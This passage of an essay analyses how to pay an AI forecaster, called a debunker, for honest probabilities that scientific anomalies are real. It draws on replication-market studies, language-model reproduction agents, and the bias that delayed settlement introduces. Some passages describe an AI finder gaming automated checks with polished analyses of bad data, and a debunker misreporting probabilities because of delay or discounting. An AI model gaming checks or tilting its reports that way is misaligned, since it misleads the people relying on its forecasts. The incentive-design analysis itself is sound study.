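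For baseline-relative Brier pay, the correction is equivalent to paying for a forecast of the test result and multiplying the payment by 1/0.85², so the choice between them depends on convenience and the risk of using the wrong error rates. The correction is more convenient because debunkers can state the number users want, and claims with different tests are comparable. Forecasting the test result is safer when the error rates may be wrong. Suppose the laboratory assumes that f is 5% when it is really 10%. Under the corrected payment, a debunker that knows the true rate and is certain a claim is an artifact maximizes its expected payment by stating about 6%. A debunker that forecasts the test result states 10%, which is correct, and the laboratory can redo the conversion when it learns the true rate.

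### Unknown error rates and shared faults

*Replication Markets* (2020), about a project that collects forecasts of replications, identifies the remaining difficulty as finding a substitute for the truth whose error rates are known. A laboratory can measure some error rates by planting signals, as the Kepler team did with artificial planets and altered data. This only works for faults the laboratory can think of and simulate, and nobody would have thought to simulate the loose cable.

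Liu and Chen estimate unknown rates from how often several reports on the same question agree. They apply the method to forecasters' reports, but the algebra is the same for replications. With b as the base rate, and three replications of every claim, the laboratory can count how often one, two and three tests confirm:

a given test confirms: b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

two given tests both confirm: b(1 − m)² + (1 − b)f²

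all three confirm: b(1 − m)³ + (1 − b)f³

In the running example, these shares are 9.25%, 4.3% and 3.7%. The sharp drop from one test to two comes from false confirmations that don't recur, and the smaller drop from two to three comes from discoveries that a test occasionally misses. The three equations determine b, m and f, as long as the laboratory knows whether discoveries make up more than half of the pool. The estimates also require many claims, because they depend on rare events.

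The method requires the tests to err independently and the error rates to be the same for every claim. Shared faults violate the first condition. Suppose a single test still falsely confirms 5% of artifacts, but half of those false confirmations come from a fault that reappears in every repeat on the same apparatus. About 24 artifacts would then pass all three tests, alongside about 36 discoveries, so 40% of the claims with three confirmations would be artifacts, compared with 0.3% if the errors were independent. Solving the equations wouldn't reveal the difference, because an artifact that always replicates looks exactly like a discovery.

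Error rates also differ between claims. Tyner and colleagues report a median of 545 participants in their replications. A study of that size would almost always reach significance if the true correlation were 0.25, but only about 65% of the time if it were 0.10. A single miss rate for the whole pool would therefore be too high for strong effects and too low for weak ones.

A debunker that understands the apparatus will often know more than the laboratory about how a particular test could go wrong. Suppose it gives the early neutrinos a 1% chance of being real, a 60% chance of coming from a persistent timing fault, and a 39% chance of coming from some other error that a repeat would falsely confirm only 5% of the time. It should then forecast a 63% chance that a repeat on the same detector will confirm the effect. If the laboratory converts that forecast using its average error rates, it will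 conclude that the claim has a 68% chance of being a discovery. The corrected payment has the same flaw, because the debunker would do best to report 68% itself, even though it believes the chance is 1%.

The laboratory can avoid this by asking for forecasts of more than one test. The same debunker would give a 63% chance of confirmation on OPERA and about 6% on a different detector with its own timing system. The gap points to the instrument as the likely cause and helps the laboratory choose which test to run.

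### What automated reproduction can settle

Language models have recently made repeat analyses much cheaper. One human effort needed 507 analysts and several years to reanalyze 100 published studies. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave 180 studies from SCORE to an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent received the paper, a claim and the data for each study, but not the original code, and wrote its own analysis. It ran five times per study, with a $5 limit per run.

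The agent produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of them, and its effect size was within 0.05 of the original (in Cohen's d) in 24%. On 82 studies that human analysts had also examined, the agent agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the humans 83%. Two other models gave broadly similar results on the full set.

An agent can agree with a paper without being accurate. The agent's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those of the human analysts. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the instructions they gave the agent may have kept it closer to the paper's approach, while the humans were free to choose other defensible analyses. The models may also have seen some of the papers in training, although the results were largely unchanged in a memorization test. An agent would have neither advantage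 with a new anomaly that has no published analysis.

Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the agent may have made a mistake or the claim may have been vague enough to allow several reasonable analyses. Agreement was lower when the original data were unavailable and the agent analyzed data from a replication instead. A laboratory therefore shouldn't record a claim as an artifact just because an agent fails to recover it. If the agent finds a specific coding error and fixing it makes the anomaly disappear, that is enough evidence to settle the claim.

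Reanalysis can't settle a claim when the problem lies in how the data were collected. OPERA's team got comparable results from several statistical methods because every method started from the same timestamps. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that reproducing a result from the original data doesn't test whether it holds in new data. They also warn that authors may start optimizing their work to pass automated checks. An AI finder rewarded for reproducible claims would have the same incentive, and it could pass the check with a clean, well-documented analysis of data from a broken sensor.

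Claims about computation are an exception, because an agent can generate new data by rerunning the experiment. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday, trained to recreate figures from papers on machine learning and its scientific uses without seeing the original figures. Each task allowed 60 minutes and a seventh of one graphics processor, so the agent often had to run a smaller version of the experiment. Another model graded the attempts and scored Faraday higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8.

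Those grades would be unsuitable for settling a debunker's forecasts. The grader scores five things, including how closely the new figure matches the original and how well the attempt supports the paper's claim. An agent that correctly showed a published result to be an artifact could lose marks on both. Before a laboratory uses such an agent to settle claims, it would need a grader that judges whether the experiment was sound, whatever its result, and a separate rule, written in advance, for what the result means. It would also need to know how often a scaled-down run misses an effect that appears only at full size.

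## How well people and machines forecast replication

Proper scoring is useful only if someone can give an informative probability before the replication takes place. Researchers have tested whether people and software can do this, mostly by asking them which published findings in psychology and other social sciences will replicate. People's forecasts carry some information, and machines' forecasts have recently begun to. But about half of the claims they judged replicated, which is far from the rate a debunker faces.

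### Hanson's proposal to bet on science

The idea of paying for such forecasts is older than the replication projects. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions reward researchers for being popular rather than right, and proposed betting markets on scientific questions. He also devised the market scoring rule, which pays each forecaster for improving on the previous report.

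He explains the contract with a bet on the weather. For $10, a bank sells a pair of coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and the buyer can keep one coupon and sell the other. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the market price implies a 32% chance of rain. Traders expect to profit by buying if they think the chance is higher and by selling if they think it is lower. For a scientific claim, a panel of judges decides which coupon pays, possibly decades later.

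A small market may not hold enough money to pay a judge. Hanson proposes an "audit lottery" to solve this. Suppose the market holds $10, the judge charges $5, and the rules allow the judge to take at most a tenth of the money. The $10 is gambled for roughly a one-in-five chance of $50. If the gamble loses, every coupon becomes worthless and nobody needs a verdict. If it wins, the coupons are worth five times as much, and the judge's $5 fee is within the limit.

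A funder could also subsidize a market through an automated trader that always offers a price. On balance, the subsidy goes to people who move the price toward the eventual verdict. In one of Hanson's invented examples, a foundation subsidizes a market on whether the electron neutrino's mass is above a certain value. A laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass, quietly bets against a high value, publishes, and sells its bets once the price has fallen. It makes $400,000, which covers the cost of the measurement.

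The blog post *Prediction Markets for Science* (Simply Statistics, 2015) objects that only an experiment can really show whether a hypothesis is true, and that few bettors will have run one because the market is meant to avoid the cost of experiments. Hanson's laboratory would be an exception, but it needs a market where it could win hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the markets researchers have actually run, they gave each trader $50 or $100.

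### The first replication markets

Almenberg and colleagues tested Hanson's idea in the laboratory before anyone applied it to replications, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a paper on a later set of markets. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues then ran markets in 2012 and 2014 on 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to replicate (*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, 2015). For nearly all of the studies, a contract paid $1 if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and nothing otherwise, so a price of 55 cents implied a 55% chance. About 45 researchers traded in each round with $100 each, and none could bet on a replication they were helping to run.

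The software set prices using the logarithmic version of Hanson's rule. A trader who put her whole $100 into a study priced at 50% would push the price up to 82%. Under this rule, she would gain about $49 if the study replicated and lose her $100 if it didn't. To maximize her average winnings, she should make this trade only if she believes the chance of replication is 82%, and buy less if her estimate is lower. The organizers paid out about five months after trading closed, and settled contracts on unfinished replications at the market price.

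Of the 41 replications completed by then, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets correctly forecast 29 of the 41, or 71%. Dreber and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but always forecasting failure would have been right 61% of the time. In a survey of the same people before trading, the average forecast was right 58% of the time, and weighting the answers by self-reported expertise reduced this to 50%.

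*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these markets with three later sets, for 103 findings in all. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be chance. Traders were too optimistic, with an average price of 63% when only 49% of the findings replicated. Most of the markets' mistakes were predictions that a finding would replicate. About a third of those predictions were wrong, compared with 3 of the 31 predictions that a finding would fail.

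A much simpler method does nearly as well as the markets. A finding's p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, and Gordon and colleagues split the findings at a p-value of 0.005. Those at or below it replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28%. A rule using only the p-value would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets. Market prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the p-value split did (0.46), so the traders had some information beyond that split.

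About 65% of the eventual reduction in the markets' error happened within the first hour of trading. This fits the objection in Simply Statistics. The traders were pooling judgments they could form by reading the papers, which is useful to a laboratory but adds no new evidence.

### Forecasts by people in the SCORE program

The SCORE program, whose replications the previous section described, also collected forecasts for 3,000 papers through two projects. Replication Markets used surveys and markets that rewarded accurate forecasts. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim under a set procedure, and a formula combined their estimates. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked both sets of forecasts against 37 independent replications with high statistical power.

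The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen claim that failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The debunker in the running example has an AUC of 0.78. AUC measures discrimination but not calibration, since halving every forecast preserves the ranking and therefore the AUC.

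Replication Markets and repliCATS both had a median AUC of 0.76. Replication Markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and repliCATS 68%, a gap of about two claims out of 37. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a news release from the nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, gives higher success rates of 76% and 78%, but it uses each method's best-performing metric. All of these figures are rough because there were so few replications. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, the standard error of an AUC of 0.76 is about 0.08.

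Markets did less well on another set of studies. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast replications of classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. A team at the University of Hong Kong, mostly students, ran the replications. Traders received $50 each and could read the original articles and the replication plans. They expected 70% of the studies to replicate, and 57% did.

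The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. It was 0.08 for the 12 studies in the first round and 0.56 for the 16 in the second, but the samples are too small to tell whether the rounds differed. The markets were right about 18 of the 28 studies, and their Brier score was 0.22. A constant forecast of 57% would have scored 0.245, although nobody could have known that number beforehand. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. They conclude that forecasts should complement replications rather than replace them.

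It isn't clear that expertise helps. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, used group discussion to collect forecasts on 100 claims and ran 29 new replications. Experienced participants classified 61% of claims correctly and beginners 69%. The difference was not significant, but a laboratory would not have improved accuracy here by choosing forecasters for their credentials.

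### Machines that imitated expert opinion

SCORE also funded three automated systems, which *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluates. One used a prediction market with software traders. The others used techniques such as models of a paper's measurable features, analysis of its arguments and knowledge graphs. All three failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

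Their training target may be part of the reason. SCORE had many human judgments but few replication results, so the teams designed the systems to predict experts' judgments. The systems matched the distribution of those judgments modestly well, but a program can learn that experts usually give middling probabilities without learning which claims deserve high ones. Someone who trains a debunker on experts' opinions of anomalies would run the same risk, and would need to test the debunker on settled claims to detect the problem.

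### Three rounds of the prediction challenge

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to outside teams with its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). In the first round, ten teams received hundreds of results from earlier replication projects as training data, then forecast 132 new claims from the social and behavioral sciences. For each claim they had the text, information about the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use language models or any other automated method. The outcomes were not yet public, so no model could have memorized them.

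The Center scored the forecasts by Brier score and compared them with stating 50% for every claim, which always scores 0.25. None of the ten teams in this round beat that baseline, though all of them beat random numbers, which score about 0.33 on average. The claims that teams rated in their top fifth were only four percentage points more likely to replicate than those in their bottom fifth.

In the second round, all 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 claims. By then they could train on the first round's outcomes, which came from the same program as the new claims. Seven teams were also new, and some may have used better language models, so the results don't show which change mattered most. According to the Center for Open Science, both calibration and discrimination improved. Claims in the top fifth replicated about 78% of the time and those in the bottom fifth about 33%. *Predicting Replicability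 Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, the organizers' preprint, gives a median AUC of 0.53 in the first round and 0.66 in the second. People achieved 0.76 in SCORE, though on different claims.

Results were worse in the third round, when only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science scored them on 41 claims from a replication project on health behavior, whereas the earlier rounds had used SCORE's claims. The forecasts still discriminated, with replication rates of 61% in the top fifth and 29% in the bottom fifth. Calibration was noticeably worse, especially among the most confident forecasts, where far fewer claims replicated than the teams had predicted.

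The organizers suggest that teams anchored on the replication rates they had already seen, 52% and 55%, when the rate in the third round was 46%. This probably explains only part of the decline. If a team's forecasts were well calibrated except that each was 10 percentage points too high, its Brier score would rise by 0.10², or 0.01. That could raise a team's score from 0.245 to 0.255, but it can't account for the much higher scores of several teams. The change of field may have mattered more, since a model can learn cues from one literature that mislead it in another. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because with 41 claims the standard error of the replication rate is about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the drop from 55% to 46%.

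The Center reported each team's best set of forecasts from the challenge, picked after the outcomes were known, which makes every round look somewhat better than it was. It also offered prizes to the top three teams, which gives weaker forecasters a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. There is no evidence that any team did, but exaggeration would produce the same pattern of overconfident forecasts and widely spread scores.

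The Center is aiming for a Brier score consistently below 0.20, which it considers necessary before automated forecasts can be a practical way to evaluate research. Giving each of Gordon and colleagues' 103 findings a 74% or 28% chance of replicating, depending on its p-value, would have scored just under 0.20. That score is optimistic because the two percentages come from the same outcomes, but it suggests that the target is not especially ambitious. Brian Nosek, the Center's executive director, told The New York Times (2026) in April that AI forecasts pick up some signal but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could rely on them alone. The Center has promised a fuller analysis of the challenge in autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems.

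### Why these results may not carry over to anomalies

The table compares the accuracy of the forecasts with the highest accuracy possible from giving the same answer for every finding. The second row includes nearly all the findings in the first.

| Forecasts | Claims settled | Share that replicated | Forecasts correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology markets, 2012 and 2014 | 41 | 39% | 71% | 61% |
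| Four market projects, pooled | 103 | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Markets on the Hong Kong replications | 28 | 57% | 64% | 57% |
| Prediction challenge, round 1 (median) | 132 | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Prediction challenge, round 2 (median) | 130 | 55% | 63% | 55% |

In the running example, always answering "artifact" is right 95% of the time, and giving every claim a 5% chance of being real yields a Brier score of 0.0475. Beating 0.25 in such a pool would therefore not show skill. The ability to rank claims could still carry over, but a ranking that is useful when half the claims are real can be of limited use when few are.

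The pooled markets show how much the base rate matters. Traders priced 48 of the 51 successful findings above 50%, and about 24 of the 52 failures. If they separated discoveries from artifacts equally well in the running example, they would flag 47 of the 50 discoveries and about 440 of the 950 artifacts. Only about 10% of their flagged claims would be discoveries, compared with 44% of the debunker's. The flags would still make a decent first filter, because the laboratory could set aside half the pool and lose only three discoveries, but they would be a poor way to choose 20 claims for telescope time. Traders who knew that discoveries were rare would set lower prices, and the highest-priced claims might be much more promising than the average flagged claim, but none of these studies had a suitable pool to test this.

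Miscalibration would also do more damage. In the market studies, people overestimated the replication rate by 13 to 16 percentage points. Adding 14 points to every forecast raises the Brier score of an otherwise calibrated forecaster by about 0.02. The informed debunker's advantage over always answering 5% is 0.011, so the same optimism would make its score worse than that of the constant answer. People might well be too skeptical about anomalies instead, and the error can't be corrected without knowing its direction.

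Published findings have also been through a filter that raw anomalies have not. Dreber and colleagues used the market prices and the studies' power and false-positive rates to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true at each stage. The median was 9% before the original experiment and 56% after it. A successful replication raised the median to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%. The hypotheses started out almost as unlikely as the anomalies in the running example, and the original experiments had filtered out many of the false ones before anyone placed a bet. Since the prices were too high on average, the true initial median may have been below 9%.

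The cues may not carry over either. A weak p-value is a good warning when many failures come from chance and small samples, but a p-value doesn't show whether an instrument is faulty. A forecaster who relied on it would have been confident that OPERA's neutrinos really arrived early. However, the traders only read papers, while a debunker can examine the timing records and rerun the analysis, so a good one could do considerably better than any of these markets.

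A direct test would need many more settled claims. With a replication rate of one half, 37 claims include about 18 successes, but 37 anomalies at a base rate of 5% would include about two discoveries, too few to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. Getting 18 discoveries would take replication attempts on roughly 370 anomalies, with every forecast recorded beforehand. Traders in the first psychology markets waited about five months to be paid, but other teams had already scheduled those replications, and the wait would be longer for most anomalies.

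## What delay does to honest reporting

Anomalies in physics have taken from a few months to several decades to settle, and some are still open. A long wait makes any reward less valuable. If discoveries and artifacts take different lengths of time to settle, the wait also changes which stated probability gives the debunker the highest expected reward.

### How long anomalies take to settle

OPERA's claim of faster-than-light neutrinos lasted from September 2011 until the team's checks that winter, and BICEP2's claim to have detected gravitational waves lasted about a year. The Pioneer anomaly took much longer to resolve. In 1998 a team reported that the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft were slowing down slightly more than gravity could explain. According to *The Pioneer Anomaly* (2013), NASA had first noticed the effect in 1980. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014)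 describes hundreds of papers that followed, most of them proposing changes to gravity or new physical forces.

The physicist Jonathan Katz suggested an ordinary explanation almost at once. The spacecraft carried nuclear generators, and heat leaving a body unevenly gives it a tiny push. Pioneer produced more than 2,000 watts of heat, and *The Pioneer Anomaly* (2010), a review by other researchers, calculates that 65 watts beamed in one direction would have been enough to explain the anomaly. But nobody had the temperature data to make more than a rough estimate.

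For *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (2012), Turyshev, Toth and colleagues recovered the spacecraft's telemetry and built a thermal model from the surviving blueprints. Heat accounted for about 80% of the anomaly, and the rest was within the margin of error, which came mainly from uncertainty about how the paint on the generators had aged. The 2013 paper still objects that a fading heat source can't produce a constant push, but Turyshev and colleagues note that a slowly weakening push fits the tracking data better than a constant one. A debunker that blamed heat in 1998 would have waited 14 years to be rewarded.

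The DAMA signal has lasted even longer. If our galaxy sits in a cloud of dark matter particles, the Earth moves through the cloud fastest around June, and a detector should count slightly more collisions then. In 1997 the DAMA team, working under the same Italian mountain that later housed OPERA, reported a hint of this yearly variation in sodium iodide crystals. The successor experiment, DAMA/LIBRA, kept detecting it until data-taking ended in 2024. *Hunting dark matter* (2026) gives the combined significance as 15.3 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

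Other kinds of detector found nothing, but comparing their results with DAMA's required assumptions about how dark matter interacts with different materials. A direct test needed the same kind of crystal, which is hard to make pure enough, and several years of data. COSINE-100 in South Korea began in 2016 and ANAIS-112 in Spain in 2017. *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (2025) pools about six years of data from each and finds no yearly cycle. It excludes DAMA's signal at 4.7 standard deviations in one energy range and 3.5 in a narrower one.

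The cause of DAMA's signal is still unknown. Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, discuss one possible cause, DAMA's practice of subtracting each year's average count, which can turn a slow drift into a false yearly rhythm. When the COSINE team treated its own data this way, it got a rhythm of about the right size that peaked at the wrong time of year. Matching DAMA's result would require a steadily rising background, which is hard to justify physically, and DAMA has not released the data that would let outsiders check. Whether the claim is settled therefore depends on the resolution rule. The claim failed in 2025 if the rule requires a replication with the same material, but it is still open after 29 years if the rule requires identifying the cause.

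| Anomaly | Reported | Settled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA's early neutrinos | 2011 | 2012 | Artifact |
| BICEP2's B-modes | 2014 | 2015 | Artifact |
| Pioneer's extra deceleration | 1998 | 2012 | Artifact |
| DAMA's yearly rhythm | 1997 | 2025, if a failed replication is enough | Not replicated, cause unknown |
| Solar neutrino deficit | Decades before 2002 | 2002 | Discovery |
| LUX-ZEPLIN's single event | 2026 | Still open | Unknown |

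The last row describes a single collision in a liquid-xenon detector. In *Nuclear interference versus dark sector excitation*, Khan and Capozziello (2026) estimated that it favors one kind of dark matter interaction by about 3.3 standard deviations, before correcting for the number of places such an event could have turned up. In *The Search for a Top Dark Matter Candidate Was Losing Hope*, Michelman (2026) reported in November that physicists were still working to confirm it.

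These are famous cases, not a representative sample, and nobody appears to have recorded how long a whole pool of anomalies took to settle. They do suggest that the time can depend on whether the anomaly is an artifact or a discovery. One loose cable is enough to refute a discovery claim, while establishing a discovery usually requires building another instrument and ruling out the alternatives. But a discovery can also be settled faster than an artifact. If LUX-ZEPLIN's event is real, more events like it might appear fairly soon, whereas if it isn't, their absence will become convincing only gradually.

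### Late pay, retired models and slow lessons

Suppose first that the delay doesn't depend on whether the claim is an artifact or a discovery. Earlier, checking a claim was worth $1.12 to a debunker that could earn up to $100 per forecast. If the debunker's owner discounts future money at 10% a year and every claim takes ten years to resolve, that check is worth only 43 cents today, so a larger number of checks will cost more than they earn.

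Retirement is a bigger problem for software. A person can wait ten years for a payment, but no large language model is yet ten years old. If the developer has a 30% chance of replacing the debunker each year, the debunker has only a 2.8% chance of still being in use when a ten-year claim settles. If a replaced debunker gets no reward, that alone reduces the value of the check to about 3 cents.

Delay also slows learning, even for a debunker willing to wait indefinitely. A model in training can't learn from outcomes that haven't arrived, and by the time they do, the instruments and the model may both have changed. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the human forecasting tournaments behind the research on "superforecasters", unusually accurate amateur forecasters, used questions that would resolve soon so that participants got rapid feedback.

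None of this gives the debunker a reason to lie. Cutting every payment by the same proportion leaves the best report where it was.

### When discoveries and artifacts settle at different speeds

Now let the speeds differ. Say that a payment of 1 is worth w1 on average when the claim proves to be a discovery and w0 when it proves to be an artifact, after allowing for how late the payment comes and the chance that it never comes. If the debunker believes that the claim has probability p of being a discovery, the expected value of stating r is

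p·w1·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·w0·S(r, 0)

where S is the scoring rule, as before. Dividing by the total weight, p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0, doesn't change which r is best. The result is the expected score on an ordinary claim, with no delay, whose probability of being a discovery is

q = p·w1 / (p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0)

The debunker therefore does best under any strictly proper rule by stating q instead of p. If w1 equals w0, the weights cancel and q = p. Otherwise, the delay multiplies the stated odds of a discovery by w1/w0.

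The same formula applies when a laboratory scores only the claims that have settled, with weights equal to the shares of discoveries and artifacts that have done so. Suppose 60% of the artifacts in the running example settle in the first year, but only 10% of the discoveries. The laboratory then has outcomes for 570 artifacts and 5 discoveries. The apparent base rate falls from 5% to about 0.9%, and the odds on every claim shrink by a factor of six. If the debunker gives a claim a 44% chance of being real, it scores best on average by reporting about 12%. Even for its 20 strongest flags, which have an 80% chance of being real, the best report is 40%.

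So the bias towards "artifact" returns even though the scoring rule is strictly proper. The next table shows expected totals under the Brier score with a 5% baseline.

| What the debunker states | After one year | Once every claim has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Its real beliefs, 44.1% or 2.1% | −1.6 | +11.2 |
| The tilted numbers, 11.6% or 0.4% | +1.3 | +3.7 |
| 0% for every claim | +0.9 | −2.5 |
| 5% for every claim | 0 | 0 |

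After a year, the honest debunker scores worse than a program that prints 0% for everything. A laboratory choosing between the models then would discard the better one. Lowering the baseline to 0.9% wouldn't change the ranking, because it would shift every total by the same amount.

The debunker needn't be impatient or cunning for this to happen. In the first year's outcomes, about 3 of the 26 settled flags are real, which is 12%. A model trained on those outcomes will learn to say 12%, and it will look well calibrated until the slow discoveries come in. (If the laboratory also declines to test the claims its debunker dismisses, some of those discoveries will never come in, which is a separate problem.)

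Impatience produces the same bias toward "artifact" even when the laboratory eventually scores every claim. Suppose artifacts settle after one year and discoveries after ten. A debunker that discounts future scores at 10% a year and believes a claim has a 44% chance of being a discovery does best to report 25%. If it doesn't discount but has a 30% chance of being replaced each year, its best report is about 3%.

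The V-shaped rule is less sensitive to delay because it uses only whether the report is above or below the base rate. With its tip at 5% and the first-year speeds, a 44% claim still scores better when reported as above the base rate, but claims between 5% and about 24% would score better when reported as below it.

The bias reverses if discoveries settle faster than artifacts. If 60% of discoveries and 10% of artifacts settle in the first year, the apparent base rate is 24%. The debunker then does best by reporting its 44% claims as 83% and its 2.1% claims as 12%. This could happen if the laboratory confirmed a discovery as soon as a replication succeeded but recorded an artifact only after somebody found the cause, as with Pioneer.

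### Questions that close early

Human forecasting platforms have made this mistake. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examine the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites on the same software. The rule averaged a daily Brier penalty over the time a question was open. This is a problem because many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and they close early if it does.

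In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. Suppose a forecaster states one probability for the first two weeks and, if the question is still open after that, switches to zero. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52. This is the tilt formula with w1 = 1 and w0 = 2/52, so the best opening report is

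0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

for an event that the forecaster believes has a 10% chance. The distortion is smaller when early and late closing dates are closer together. If an event has a 60% chance of happening at the midpoint and none afterwards, the best report is 75%. At the other extreme, Sempere and Lawsen consider a two-year question that can resolve positively only on its first day, with a probability of 1%. They give the best report as 99.86%, but that looks like a slip in the arithmetic, since their own formula gives about 88%. That is still bad enough to make the answer useless.

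The effect on real forecasts is less clear. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's probability started far too high, as one would expect from the flaw. They doubt that anyone did this deliberately. Good Judgment, the company behind the first of these sites, told them it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the US government's original forecasting tournament, where the other participants voted against fixing it. Good Judgment's in-house platform uses a proper rule.

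The fix is to divide by the question's planned duration instead of its actual one. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 whether or not the question closes early, and honest reporting is optimal again. But a question that closes early then adds very little to a forecaster's score, which Sempere and Lawsen report confuses new users of Metaculus, where this method is used.

However, a correct formula doesn't ensure that forecasters care about a score they will receive years later. One forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell commented on a question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would earn a lot of points, while a "no" could come only in about five years, when they would probably no longer care about the score. When w0 is close to zero, the best report is close to 100% for almost any belief.

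When a question stays open for years, forecasters can also improve their scores by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that the usual Brier average starts with a forecaster's first forecast, so those who start late are scored only on the period when more is known. They propose strictly proper scores that put more weight on later days, because they consider mistakes less excusable then. That makes sense for measuring people's foresight, but a laboratory deciding what to test needs the early forecast. It would do better to require a report by a set day and score that report.

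### Putting a date in the question

The laboratory can give every claim a deadline by asking a question such as "Will an independent replication confirm this by the end of 2030?" Any claim not confirmed by then counts as a "no". The laboratory should pay for all claims on the same day, including those that replications confirm in 2027. If it paid for confirmed claims earlier, a "yes" would be worth more to an impatient debunker than a "no". Paying for them all on the same day makes w1 equal to w0, so the debunker has no reason to misreport.

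But the question is now whether a replication will confirm the claim by 2030, not whether the claim is a discovery. Suppose that replications will confirm 40% of discoveries by that date and, for simplicity, no artifacts. The honest answer for a claim with a 44% chance of being a discovery is then 18%. If the laboratory knows the 40%, it can divide by it to recover the original belief, as it could with a replication that misses some discoveries. The gain from investigating shrinks in the same way, to 16% (0.4²) of its earlier value under the Brier score.

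Some claims will also settle more slowly than average, so a single correction will be wrong for them. Under a ten-year deadline, the solar neutrino deficit would have counted as a "no", and the laboratory would have rewarded a debunker that blamed the solar models. A later deadline would reduce such errors but lengthen the wait.

Asking for three probabilities keeps more information, because the debunker can say how likely the claim is to be confirmed by the date, explained as an artifact by then, or still open. With the first-year speeds used above, its honest answer for a 44% claim is about 4%, 34% and 62%. The Brier and logarithmic scores both extend to three outcomes. A reader can then see that the chance of confirmation by the date is low mostly because confirmation is slow, and the laboratory can check the forecasts of how long claims take to settle. Of the remedies here, a dated question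 with all scores awarded on the same day is the easiest to get right, as long as nobody reads "not confirmed by 2030" as "artifact".

### Weighting the claims that have settled

If the laboratory wants to score the original question while some claims are still unsettled, it can give more weight to settled claims of the kind that settles more slowly. In the running example, each settled discovery would count 10 times (1/0.10) and each settled artifact 1.67 times (1/0.60). These weights cancel w1 and w0, so reporting one's real belief is again the best strategy.

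The speeds are hard to know. The laboratory can't yet tell whether an open claim is a discovery, so it has to estimate the speeds from older claims, and DAMA shows that even old claims may not have settled. If the laboratory thinks that 20% of discoveries settle in the first year when only 10% do, the odds on a discovery are still too low by a factor of two, and a 44% claim is best reported at 28%. The scores are also noisy, because each settled discovery counts ten times and, when five are expected, there is an 11% chance of getting two or fewer.

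Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with unfinished waiting times, has a version that doesn't require knowing the speeds. Suppose the laboratory has received claims at a steady rate for five years. It can have seen one-year settlements only among the 80% of claims that are at least a year old, and four-year settlements only among the 20% that are at least four years old. It therefore weights a claim that took one year by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a claim that took four years by 1/0.2 = 5. These weights depend only on filing dates and observed delays, and they correct for recent claims having had less time to settle.

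Weighting can't correct for a kind of claim that the laboratory has never seen settle. If half of all discoveries take more than five years to settle and almost no artifacts do, the odds on a discovery are still too low by a factor of two after the correction. For a young project, this method is best for removing the distortion among claims that settle at fast or medium speed, but the project still has to wait for the slow ones.

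### Holding the pay in escrow

The laboratory can also compensate the debunker for waiting. It sets aside money when the debunker reports, and pays the score with interest when the claim settles. If the interest rate matches the debunker's discount rate, a late payment is worth as much as an early one, and delay no longer distorts the report. At 10% a year, a payment of 1 becomes 2.59 after ten years. A lower rate removes only part of the distortion. In the earlier example, where artifacts took one year to settle and discoveries took ten, paying 4% interest to a debunker that discounts at 10% raises its best report from 25% to 32% for a claim with a 44% chance of being a discovery.

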